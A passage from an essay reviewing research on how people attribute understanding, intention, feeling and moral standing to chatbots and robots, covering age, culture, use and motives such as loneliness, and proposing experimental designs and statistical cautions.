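Conversation with a robot can prompt stronger claims. In *"Robovie, you'll have to go into the closet now"* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that people were secretly controlling. An experimenter then interrupted a game to put the robot in a closet, and it objected that this was unfair. Most of the children believed it was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment. But they also thought people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or be paid. More than half of the 15-year-olds still saw it as having a mind and some moral standing, though less so than the younger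 children.

These age differences suggest that children learn to attribute less to machines, but neither study followed the same children as they grew up. In the study of Alexa, the oldest children were born before Amazon released it and the youngest were born after, so the difference between them might persist when the younger ones turn 11. Very young children are also more inclined to answer "yes" to an adult's questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the children gave different answers about different machines.

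The decline doesn't simply continue through adulthood, either. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites studies in which younger adults anthropomorphised more than older ones. However, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten countries, found that ratings of how humanlike a chatbot seemed rose with age and then fell. The published coefficients imply a peak in the late forties. This may be because people of that age have had less practice with chatbots than 20-year-olds and have more patience with them than 75-year-olds, but the study didn't test either explanation.

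### Comparing countries

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a Polish survey of 1,736 people, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100. Seventy-four per cent attributed at least minimal consciousness to it, a share the preprint describes as close to earlier US findings. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents were slightly less sceptical.

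The Polish figure is about 7 points higher than the 2023 US survey's and 17 points higher than the 2024 one's. The two US samples differ by 10 points themselves, so the comparison gives little reason to think that Poles and Americans disagree. All three figures also include people who chose as little as 2 out of 100.

The way a survey asks about consciousness can affect the answers more than the country where it is asked. In 2024, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, then rate it on 5-point scales. Seventy-five per cent rated it at least somewhat "conscious". In the US survey of the same year, half the participants chose 6 or lower out of 100. The other nine countries may account for part of the gap, but people who have just had a prompt, relevant reply may also use "conscious" to mean attentive. When the researchers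 asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

Translation makes a word like "consciousness" even harder to compare. The Spanish "conciencia" can mean either consciousness or conscience, and the Polish "świadomość" covers awareness as well as consciousness. Agreeing that a chatbot is aware of what you said commits you to much less than agreeing that it has experiences.

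People also use rating scales differently. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do, whatever the subject, while people in some other countries are more likely to agree or to choose the ends. Two people with the same opinion of a chatbot may therefore rate it 3 and 4 out of 5. Asking both to rate a calculator and a human stranger would help show whether this is happening, because a habit of choosing high numbers would raise those ratings too.

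These problems affect the best-known claim about culture, that people in East Asia attribute more mind to machines than Westerners do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites several studies that suggest this. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) reports that Chinese users approached chatbots and similar programs more socially and emotionally than US users, who focused more on tasks. It suggests that a cultural value called technological animism may encourage people to see such programs as having emotions.

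PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes research in which Folk, Wu and Heine asked people about imagined conversations. In one study of 675 university students, those of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those of European background did. A greater tendency to anthropomorphise technology statistically explained the cultural differences, and exposure to chatbots did not fully account for them. But people who expect to enjoy talking to a chatbot may not attribute feelings to it once they have talked to it.

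In the ten-country study, where people did have a conversation, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany averaged 3.29 out of 5 for how humanlike the chatbot seemed, while Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the scores, so some gap was guaranteed, and most countries had only 100 participants. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general East Asian tendency to see chatbots as humanlike. The study did not cover China, where the researchers could not get access to the model.

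The participants also judged different conversations, because they chose their own topics and chatted in their own languages, and a model may sound warmer in Portuguese than in Korean. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot itself. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emoji, varied its response speed, and showed more warmth and empathy. Participants rated it more humanlike than the plainest version, by about 0.39 points out of 5, but not significantly more conscious or intelligent.

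According to the abstract, this design increased anthropomorphism in every country sampled. In the results, however, the combined changes significantly raised the humanlike rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Indian and Egyptian ratings may have had less room to rise. Japanese participants also reported less trust in one of the humanlike versions and were less inclined to use it again. The researchers suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may make people quicker to notice something inauthentic.

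*Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* describes culture as the values, beliefs and norms a group shares, shaped by its history, language and geography. Culture defined this broadly explains little until a study measures one of its parts. For example, if animism explains why Chinese users treat chatbots as companions, then Chinese users with more animist beliefs should do so more than those with less animist beliefs, even when both groups have used chatbots equally often.

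### Does use come first?

Some surveys find that people who use chatbots more also attribute more consciousness to them. Frequent use could lead people to attribute consciousness, since they see more apologies, jokes and expressions of concern. But people who readily see minds in machines may also enjoy chatbots more and therefore use them more. Banks and Li argue that perceiving a mind in an AI influences how good a companion it seems, which would produce the same correlation. Something else, such as loneliness, could increase both chatbot use and the tendency to attribute consciousness.

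The correlation isn't always there. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had used AI a lot and people who had used it little in how humanlike they found the chatbot. But everyone rated it after chatting with it. If most of the effect of use comes in the first few minutes, the conversation could have removed an earlier difference between the two groups.

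Chen and colleagues' second study included a small experiment on use. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared answers from an invented model called Theta, either before or after they rated language models' capacities. In the groups that had watched the companion or tool video, people who had already used Theta's answers gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 versus 5.83 in the companion group, and 4.79 versus 5.33 in the tool group). Emotional ratings were not lower overall.

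This is weak evidence that use in general lowers attribution. The effect on cognitive ratings was not significant across all participants, and half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, which gave people good reason to think less of its reasoning. The result does suggest that what people learn from use depends on what the machine does, and that people may see an unreliable source of facts as less intelligent without becoming less likely to think it has feelings.

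Cognitive ratings also fell between the two studies, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while emotional ratings stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But the two studies had different participants, and the researchers selected the second group by how often they used language models instead of how much they said they knew about AI. The fall may therefore not reflect a change in any one person's view.

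Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether attribution rises after use does, but not whether use caused the rise. A breakup, for example, could lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to want it to care. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning what people use, as Kirk and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which reports trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. After a month, people saw the relationship-seeking versions as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and were more likely to believe that AI in general is conscious.

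This is the best evidence here that experience with a chatbot can raise attribution, because the participants did not choose which version they got. But it concerns a particular kind of experience. A month with a chatbot that looks up train times might have no such effect, or might make people think of it as more of a tool. The influence could also run both ways. If the woman finds the chatbot caring, she may talk to it more, and a relationship-seeking chatbot will then give her more reasons to think it cares.

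## How motives raise or lower attributed minds

The woman wrote to the chatbot at night, when she couldn't sleep and nobody she knew was awake. If she had read "I am worried about you" over lunch with friends, she might have taken it for a stock phrase. She would have known just as much about chatbots, but she would have had less need for somebody to worry about her.

The best-known account of such differences is the three-factor theory in *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). It holds that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to understand, predict and control what is around them (effectance motivation), and when they want company (sociality motivation). Only the last two factors are motives. The first operates because people know much more about being human than about being a dog or a computer, so they reason from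 what they know. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes this first factor as cognitive and automatic, and adds that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger it.

Different motives seem to suit different attributions. Someone trying to predict a chatbot has most use for its goals and plans, while someone who wants a companion would like it to have feelings. Waytz and Young tested this pairing in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, though with countries instead of machines. They asked 77 Americans to imagine working for a government agency that wanted either to predict an enemy country's next move or to make friends with it. Participants then ranked six mental capacities by relevance to the task. Both groups ranked purposes and plans above feelings, but the gap was wider in the group that had to predict. In a second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million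 between task forces. Those who had to predict spent about $66 million on learning about the country's purposes and plans, compared with about $60 million among those who wanted an alliance.

These answers concern what people think is worth finding out about the country, not which mental capacities they think it has. A lawyer preparing to question a witness thinks more about his plans than his feelings, but she doesn't suppose that he has fewer feelings than her husband does. Waytz and Young chose to study what people focus on partly because earlier research had found that both motives affect attributions of agency and experience in much the same way. The evidence linking the wish to predict with intention, and the wish for company with feeling, is therefore stronger for what people attend to than for what they attribute.

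A third experiment, with 306 people, asked about China. Participants who wanted an alliance with China said it deserved more moral concern in a trade war (3.9 on a 7-point scale) than participants who wanted to predict its behavior (3.5). But participants' focus on China's feelings did not predict their moral concern for it. Wanting good relations with something may increase concern for it directly, without people first focusing on its feelings.

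The lawyer illustrates the main objection to this research, which is that a supposed motive may only direct people's attention or change the information they have. A lonely person, for example, may talk to a chatbot for longer and so read more of its kind remarks, and anyone who had read the same remarks might also conclude that it is kind. To meet the objection, an experiment has to keep the source and what people know about it the same, vary only what they want, and ask what they attribute to it. Attention is harder to rule out, and perhaps we shouldn't try to do so completely. If the woman concludes that the chatbot cares because wanting company made her dwell on "worried" and skip the small print, the motive has still changed her attribution.

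### Gadgets that misbehave

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports six studies of the wish to predict. The first surveyed two groups of students about their computers. In the group of 49, students whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In the group of 63, students with more trouble-prone computers were more likely to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34).

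In the next study, Waytz and colleagues described 30 gadgets to 32 people. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other, and she could not choose which. Participants, who had been told to take the questions literally, rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions, even though they liked the look of them less. Both averages were very low, at 2.0 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.7 for the predictable ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

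In another study, 55 museum visitors each typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo, which answered in random order, much like Garfinkel's counsellor. Depending on the version, Asimo said yes to two, five or eight of the ten questions. Visitors attributed the most mind to it when its answers were evenly split (1.9 out of 5) and the least when it mostly said no (1.3). The version that mostly said yes scored 1.6, which did not differ significantly from either.

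Both experiments randomly assigned the level of unpredictability, so it probably raised the ratings. But the objection still stands, because unpredictable behaviour also gives people information about the machine. A robot that says no to almost everything sounds as if it isn't listening, whereas one that gives a mixture of answers seems to have considered each question. A clock that ignores its owner's settings has "a mind of its own" in the ordinary sense of the phrase, whether or not the owner feels a need to master it.

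People who attribute minds to gadgets may mean it only as a figure of speech, so Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated gadgets. When the gadgets were unpredictable, activity increased in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that people use when thinking about other minds. This is some evidence that participants meant it literally, but Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the same region is involved in processing rewards and prediction errors.

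Their fifth study comes closest to isolating the motive. Sixty-three people watched the same six videos of a robot called R1 doing tasks such as putting dishes away, each cut off before the end. One group predicted the endings and earned a dollar for each correct answer. The other group read the two possible endings but made no prediction. Before anyone saw how the videos ended, the group paid for correct predictions attributed more mind to R1 (2.2 compared with 1.7 out of 7).

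Everyone had the same information about the robot, so this result meets that part of the objection. But only the paid group had to make predictions, and that task may bring goals to mind even when nothing depends on the predictions. A group that made unpaid predictions would have helped separate the effect of the task from that of the money. The paid group also rated R1 somewhat higher on qualities such as strength and efficiency. That increase was not significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the increase in attributed mind, so the money may just have made people more generous or more attentive.

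In the last study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the wish to predict it. They told 42 people to think of some things in human terms and others objectively. The things were a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and moving shapes. People felt that they understood and could predict things slightly better when they thought of them in human terms, but the study didn't measure how accurate their predictions were. Someone who decides that her chatbot is in a bad mood may feel better able to predict its next answer even if her predictions are no more accurate.

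### Lonely people and alarm clocks

The evidence on loneliness began with three studies in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008). In the first, lonelier people attributed more humanlike qualities to gadgets. In the other two, researchers tried to make people feel lonely. In one, according to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, people watched a film clip before choosing traits to describe a pet. Some clips were meant to induce loneliness and others fear. The results suggested that loneliness, rather than bad moods in general, affected the traits people chose.

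Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the first study with 178 people and again found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. To try to satisfy the need for company, they also asked some participants to describe someone they were close to and trusted, and to imagine being with that person. Others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. Those who had thought about someone close attributed fewer human qualities to the gadgets.

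The objection about information doesn't apply to this experiment, because both groups read the same descriptions of the same gadgets. But several minutes of thinking affectionately about a real person might make a clock seem less human to anyone, whether or not they needed company. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* also reports that attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and rejection, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. If so, how anxiously people want company may matter more than how much of it they have.

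Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) then ran a much larger test of the link with loneliness, reported in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. They surveyed 885 people in the United States about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. Reviewers had approved their plan before they collected any data, which limits the scope for picking out favourable results. They found weak or no support for the idea that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. However, people attributed more human qualities to gadgets they thought harder to control, so the correlation implied by the prediction account held up better than the one with loneliness.

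In an editor's summary, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) calls this broadly a non-replication and notes that later experiments that tried to induce loneliness had mixed results. A reviewer was concerned about how little anthropomorphism people had shown. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no mind, there is hardly any variation for loneliness to explain. The survey also reused the original study's gadgets, and a clock that runs away may have impressed people more in 2008. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, the researchers accept that the old gadgets might have contributed to the failure, but point out that critics could have objected just as easily to new ones. The survey didn't repeat any of the experiments, so it doesn't directly contradict what Bartz and her colleagues found when they reminded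 people of someone close, but it does mean we shouldn't assume that lonely people generally see more minds around them.

*Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023), however, describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others anthropomorphised robots more, especially if they were interested in interacting with robots. One way to reconcile these results with the others is to separate loneliness from the wish for company, since a lonely person may have given up on company and a sociable one may want more of it, including from a robot.

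Loneliness might also reduce the evidence people need before they attribute a mind. Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014), in *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, showed people images that blended human faces with dolls' faces. Those who felt socially disconnected needed fewer human features to see a face as alive. Everyone saw the same images, so differences in information don't explain this. But seeing a face as alive is a weaker judgment than thinking that its owner cares about you, and a chatbot that writes fluent, sympathetic replies already provides far more than the minimum evidence.

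### Which comes first with a companion chatbot

A chatbot designed for companionship is a better test than an alarm clock, because people might want its company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to such a chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Those with a stronger desire to connect with others anthropomorphised the chatbot more. The theory predicts this, and the desire to connect is closer to the supposed motive than loneliness is. But the desire to connect was not randomly assigned. People who had more of it may have told the chatbot more about themselves and received warmer replies, which would also have given them more evidence of a mind.

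Attributing a mind to a chatbot could also make people want it as a companion. Banks and Li tested this with their group of 46 people, who each talked for 15 minutes to Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Half had read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half that it had no mind or emotion. Those who read about a mind rated Jackie higher as something they could bond with and feel in step with, but not as something that could inspire or improve them.

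Banks and Li report a difference of 0.42 points on a 7-point scale, but their other statistics imply about 0.84. Their table seems to list the average for the whole sample as the average for the group told that Jackie was mindless. Even if the larger figure is correct, Jackie was still rated below the middle of the scale.

It isn't clear that attributed mind made the difference. The description of the minded Jackie also mentioned a warm personality, which is attractive in a companion regardless of mind. The description did not significantly change how much mind people attributed to Jackie, although a sample of 46 could easily be too small to detect a real change. Loneliness hardly affected the link between how much mind people saw in AI beforehand and how companionable they found Jackie. This result is little evidence for or against the three-factor theory, because it doesn't test whether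 lonely people see more mind.

Neither study shows which comes first, and the influence may run both ways. Wanting company could start the cycle in which people use a chatbot more because it seems caring, which makes it seem more caring.

Using a chatbot may change how lonely people are, which makes surveys of chatbot users especially hard to interpret. The World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier* (2017) describes four experiments in which people who felt excluded tried to compensate, for example by exaggerating how many Facebook friends they had, but not if they had first interacted with a humanlike product. This suggests that such products can satisfy some of the need for company, at least briefly. Over longer periods, use may have the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that Folk and Dunn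 surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, and linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness. If heavy users of companion apps are both lonely and convinced that their chatbot cares, loneliness may have led them to that belief, or the hours they spent with the app may have made them lonely.

### Not wanting there to be a mind

People can also be motivated to attribute less mind. Most people who eat meat dislike the thought of hurting animals, and one way to ease that discomfort is to think the animals don't have much of a mind. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) first found that people attributed less mind to animals they considered suitable to eat. That could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they think are clever. In a second study, meat-eaters attributed less mind to an animal when reminded that it would suffer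 and die for food. In a third, people attributed less mind to a food animal when they expected to eat meat soon, and those who attributed less mind to it also felt less uncomfortable.

The third study is better evidence against the objection about information than anything in the research on gadgets, because learning that beef will be served in a few minutes gives people no information about what cows can feel. Expecting to eat beef may make people think about cows as food instead of as animals, so attention could still be part of the explanation. But people were rating the animal's mind, and their ratings fell when they had a reason to want them lower.

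This seems to conflict with the finding that people attribute more capacity for pain to a robot when somebody harms it. Responsibility may explain the difference. People about to eat an animal have a reason to play down its pain that people watching someone else's cruelty do not.

People might also attribute less feeling to machines that are useful to them. Someone who gives a chatbot tedious work all day, or who is about to delete an AI companion she has grown tired of, would be more comfortable if she believed it felt nothing. A company that sells millions of copies of a program has even more to gain from that belief. But this extrapolates from cows and sheep to software, and it may not hold. Meat-eaters feel a conflict because they already believe that cows can suffer. US adults attributed very little feeling to ChatGPT in 2024, so most users probably have no conflict to resolve, and their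 ratings have little room to fall.

The effect is more likely among people who half believe that their chatbot has feelings, such as the Replika users who felt guilty about deleting theirs. If it exists, it should also be selective. A user relies on her assistant to understand her instructions, so she has reason to keep believing that it does and to doubt only that it minds following them. Motivated denial would then widen the gap between the understanding and the feeling that people attribute to chatbots, whereas people who deny a cow's mind can deny both its intelligence and its pain.

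Another possible motive is the wish for humans to remain special. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) found that after reading about advances in artificial intelligence, people rated the qualities that set humans apart from AI as more essential to being human. These ratings measured what people think makes someone human, so they don't show that people protect their own status by denying minds to machines. A person could decide that love matters more to being human than logic does without changing her opinion of the machine.

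People might change their view of what makes humans special without feeling threatened. Someone who learns that a machine can play chess has good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of what is special about people, because it no longer distinguishes them from machines. To show that threatened status lowers attribution, researchers would have to vary how threatened people feel while telling them the same things about what the machine can do, then ask them about the machine's mind. Until somebody does that, the claim that people deny machines a mind in order to feel special is a reasonable guess. Threat might also raise attributions, since people have reason to predict what a rival will do, and people who want to predict a machine may see more purpose in it.

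## How to test each step

Researchers can't tell from a single rating whether a cue, a habit or a wish produced it, so they need experiments that change one thing at a time. The results will be easier to compare if every experiment uses the same short conversation and asks about all four judgements. But first, researchers should check whether people make these judgements in the expected order.

### Counting the people who skip a step

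Suppose 1,000 people read the chatbot's exchange with the woman and answer yes or no to four questions. Did the chatbot understand her? Did it choose its words for a purpose? Does it feel anything? Could anyone wrong it by insulting it? The answers below are invented.

| Understanding | Intention | Feeling | Standing | People | Fits the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 240 | Yes |
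| Yes | No | No | No | 330 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 170 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 40 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 50 | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 30 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 20 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 20 | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | 20 | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | 10 | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 10 | No |

Of the 720 people who grant understanding, 320 (44 per cent) also grant intention. Of those, 100 (31 per cent) also grant feeling, and 60 of that group (60 per cent) also grant moral standing.

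The 840 people who fit the order give it weaker support than the total suggests, because 740 of them grant neither feeling nor moral standing and so had little chance to skip a step. Among the 260 people who grant at least one of the two, 160 skip a step. Much of the fit would also arise by chance, because most people say yes to understanding and few say yes to anything else. If the same number of people had said yes to each question but their four answers were unrelated, about 656 would still have fit the order.

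Totals alone can prove that some people skip a step, but not how many. In the invented data, 190 people grant moral standing and 160 grant feeling, so at least 30 must have granted standing without feeling, but the true number is 100. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real systems, with higher ratings for moral attributions than for perceived mind. The gap was widest for moral agency, where people rated a self-driving Tesla about as high as a chimpanzee. But moral agency is closer to responsibility than to moral standing, and when people rated how much each thing deserves moral treatment, every AI scored below an ant.

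People also misclick. If they misclicked on 2 per cent of the questions, about 78 of the 1,000 would make at least one mistake, and some of those mistakes would look like skipped steps. Researchers could ask each question twice in different words and count only the people who skip a step both times. They should also randomise the order of the questions, because someone who has just denied that the chatbot feels anything may deny it moral standing just to be consistent.

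Even if all 1,000 people fitted the order, that wouldn't show that one attribution had led to another. Everyone who can jump a bar at 1.5 metres can jump one at 1 metre, but jumping the lower bar doesn't enable anyone to jump the higher one. People may differ in how generous they are to machines, with understanding requiring a little generosity and moral standing a lot. The order would then be perfect, but persuading the woman that the chatbot understood her wouldn't make her think it had a purpose. She may also have made the judgements in a different order, for instance by feeling sorry for the chatbot and then assuming that it understood her.

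### One change for each step

Researchers can change how much understanding people attribute to the chatbot by varying the reply they read. One group reads its reply to the woman, another reads a reply it gave to somebody with a delayed train, and a third reads the original reply with the words shuffled. The first two replies are equally fluent, but only the first fits what she wrote. If people rate the chatbot's understanding lower for the second reply than for the first, they are responding to relevance. If ratings fall only for the shuffled reply, they are responding to fluency.

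To test intention, researchers could have the chatbot book the sister a follow-up appointment while the clinic's website is down. In one version it tries the clinic's app and then its phone line. In another it sends the same request to the website until the site recovers. Both versions take six attempts and get the same appointment, so if people attribute more intention to one, success or persistence can't be the reason. Another group should see the chatbot try the app and phone line while the website is working, in case people see purpose in variety alone.

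For feeling, researchers can compare responses in which a system says "I am worried about you", denies having feelings, or doesn't mention them. A useful fourth version would be "You sound worried about her", which has similar wording and warmth but describes the user's feeling. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a more ambitious test, which would vary a system's outward signs of consciousness separately from a property of the system called causal liability. Varying the signs is enough to study what people attribute to the system. Participants can't see inside it, so an inner difference could affect their ratings only through its behaviour or what they hear about it.

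To test the step to moral standing, researchers should tell people whether the source can feel, then measure what those people will give up to protect it. *Moral Concern for AI* describes a game that could measure this, in which 498 US participants played three rounds with GPT-4o. In each round they could take a small bonus, which made GPT-4o vividly simulate suffering, or refuse it, which made GPT-4o express gratitude. On average they took the bonus in only 1.4 rounds, although they were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer.

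However, participants who refused the bonus also got a more pleasant message, so some may have given up the money to avoid reading about agony, as they might switch off a gruesome film. Participants took the bonus less often in later rounds, which could mean that they had grown fond of the program or that they had learned what the messages were like. Some participants should therefore make the choice knowing that they will never see the reply.

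Participants also need to know exactly what their sacrifice achieves. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that they differed drastically in how the machine's payoffs worked and what participants were told about them. Someone who gives money to a chatbot may think she is being kind to it or that the money goes to the researchers.

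These changes will often affect more than one judgement, so every experiment should measure all four. When Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as sentient, for example, people also rated it more autonomous. If a relevant reply leads people to attribute more understanding but no more intention, the step from understanding to intention looks doubtful. If they attribute more of both, the step is possible, but the reply may have affected each judgement directly.

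### Crossing the steps with the four influences

Each change should have an effect. For example, people should see more understanding in a reply that fits. Researchers can then test whether an influence makes that effect larger or smaller.

To test automaticity, researchers could have half the participants remember six digits while they read the conversation, or answer within three seconds of finishing it. If the effect takes little effort, it should still appear under these conditions. Everyone should also answer some factual questions about the conversation, because hurried people guess more. Other participants should try to ignore the chatbot's expressions of worry, since people may be able to control an effect even if it happens quickly.

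To test learning, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a video that presents language models either as machines or as companions. They could also repeat the experiment in several countries, with participants matched for age and chatbot use. Only the video is randomly assigned, so a difference between countries could still come from something the researchers didn't match.

To test how motives affect people's ratings, researchers could make some participants feel lonely before they read the conversation, or tell some that they will earn a bonus for deleting the chatbot afterwards. Paying for accuracy would help show whether participants believe their own answers. They could bet on whether the chatbot will notice if the sister's results turn out to be for a driving test, or whether it will look for another route when it meets an obstacle. If loneliness raises ratings but not bets,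 participants probably didn't believe the higher ratings they gave. Nobody can check answers about whether the chatbot feels, so for feeling and moral standing researchers have to rely on what people will pay to protect it.

To test labels, they show identical output under different ones.

| Step and change | Automatic: memory load or deadline | Learned: video or country | Motivated: need or cost | Label: human or AI |
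|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding:** reply fits or doesn't | For: a fitting reply raises ratings as much under load. Against: load removes most of the rise. | For: the rise differs between videos or matched samples. Against: it is similar in all of them. | For: people who need advice rate the same reply higher and bet accordingly. Against: need changes neither ratings nor bets. | For: the same reply seems to show less understanding under an AI label. Against: ratings are close under both. |
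| **Intention:** detours or repetition | For: detours still look deliberate under load, and other events don't. Against: load makes everything look more deliberate, or nothing. | For: detours look more deliberate after the companion video. Against: all videos give similar ratings. | For: people who must outwit the program see more purpose in it than people who must only watch closely. Against: both see the same. | For: the same detour looks less deliberate when people think a program took it. Against: it looks equally deliberate. |
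| **Feeling:** "I am worried" or not | For: the sentence raises ratings under a deadline, and factual answers stay accurate. Against: it works only when people have time. | For: the sentence adds more after the companion video or in some samples. Against: it adds the same everywhere. | For: lonely people believe the sentence more, and people about to delete the chatbot believe it less. Against: neither differs from a neutral group. | For: the sentence adds less under an AI label. Against: it adds as much under both. |
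| **Standing:** told it feels or doesn't | For: people pay as much to protect a feeling source under load. Against: they pay only after time to think. | For: samples that accept equally that it feels pay different amounts. Against: they pay alike. | For: people who profit from harm think it less wrong than onlookers do. Against: they think it equally wrong and take the money anyway. | For: people protect an AI less than a person they believe feels the same. Against: they protect both equally. |

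A result counts against an influence only if the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter, and researchers should decide how large that is before they start. Two groups with about 200 people in total give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a label that halves this effect would take about 3,100 people in four groups, because the difference is half as large and, with the same number of people, the estimate of it is twice as uncertain. All 16 cells at that size would take about 50,000 people. It would make sense to begin with labels and expressions of feeling, where existing studies disagree and the materials are cheap.

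### Comparing p-values

If an AI label significantly lowers ratings of feeling but not ratings of understanding, it doesn't follow that the label affects feeling more. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* explains why with a made-up example about mice on a rotating rod. Drug A keeps them on for 25 seconds longer, with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = .012). Drug B keeps them on for 10 seconds longer, with the same standard error, which is not significant (p = .32). The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. That gives a p-value of about .29, so there is no good evidence that A works better than B.

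The remedy is to test the difference itself, which statisticians call an interaction. For labels, it is:

(feeling under human label − feeling under AI label) − (understanding under human label − understanding under AI label)

If average feeling falls from 40 to 15 and understanding from 70 to 60, the interaction is 25 − 10 = 15 points. When different people answer the two questions, its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), as with the mice. When the same people answer both, it is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂), where r is the correlation between the two estimated effects. If each effect has a standard error of 10 and r is 0.5, the interaction's standard error is also 10 and the p-value is about .13, which is still not significant.

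Festor and colleagues treated shared feeling as special because the label's effect on it passed their threshold while the effect on care just missed, but they did not test whether the two effects differed. Researchers in other fields often omit this test too. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a famous experiment in which the hormone oxytocin raised the amount people transferred in a game of trust (p = .04, one-tailed) but not in a game of pure risk (p = .98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether its effect differed between the games. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, only 29 per cent of studies that needed to test whether a treatment worked differently in males and females did so.

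### Assuming that one attribution caused the next

Researchers often randomise a cue, measure two attributions, and use statistics to argue that the cue changed one by changing the other. This can go wrong when a trait of the participants affects both attributions, as in an invented example. A thousand people read the chatbot's reply, half of them with the sentence "I am worried about you" and half without it. Each half contains 250 soft-hearted and 250 hard-headed people. The sentence raises the share who think the chatbot has feelings from 60 to 80 per cent among the soft-hearted and from 20 to 40 per cent among the hard-headed. But 50 per cent of the soft-hearted and 10 per cent of the hard-headed think it deserves moral standing, regardless of which version they read or whether they think it has feelings.

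| | Grant feeling | Of these, grant standing | Deny feeling | Of these, grant standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 300 | 110 (37%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Without it | 200 | 80 (40%) | 300 | 70 (23%) |

The sentence has no effect on moral standing, which 150 people grant in each half. In both halves, people who grant feeling are about 17 percentage points more likely to grant standing, but only because more of them are soft-hearted. A standard mediation analysis multiplies this gap by the sentence's 20-point effect on feeling, and so wrongly shows the sentence raising moral standing by about 3.3 points through feeling. It also gives an equal and opposite "direct" effect, which brings the total to zero. With enough participants, both effects would be statistically significant.

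Measuring soft-heartedness beforehand would help, but researchers can never be sure they have measured everything that affects both judgements. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that experiments make such causal claims easier to support but don't remove all the difficulties.

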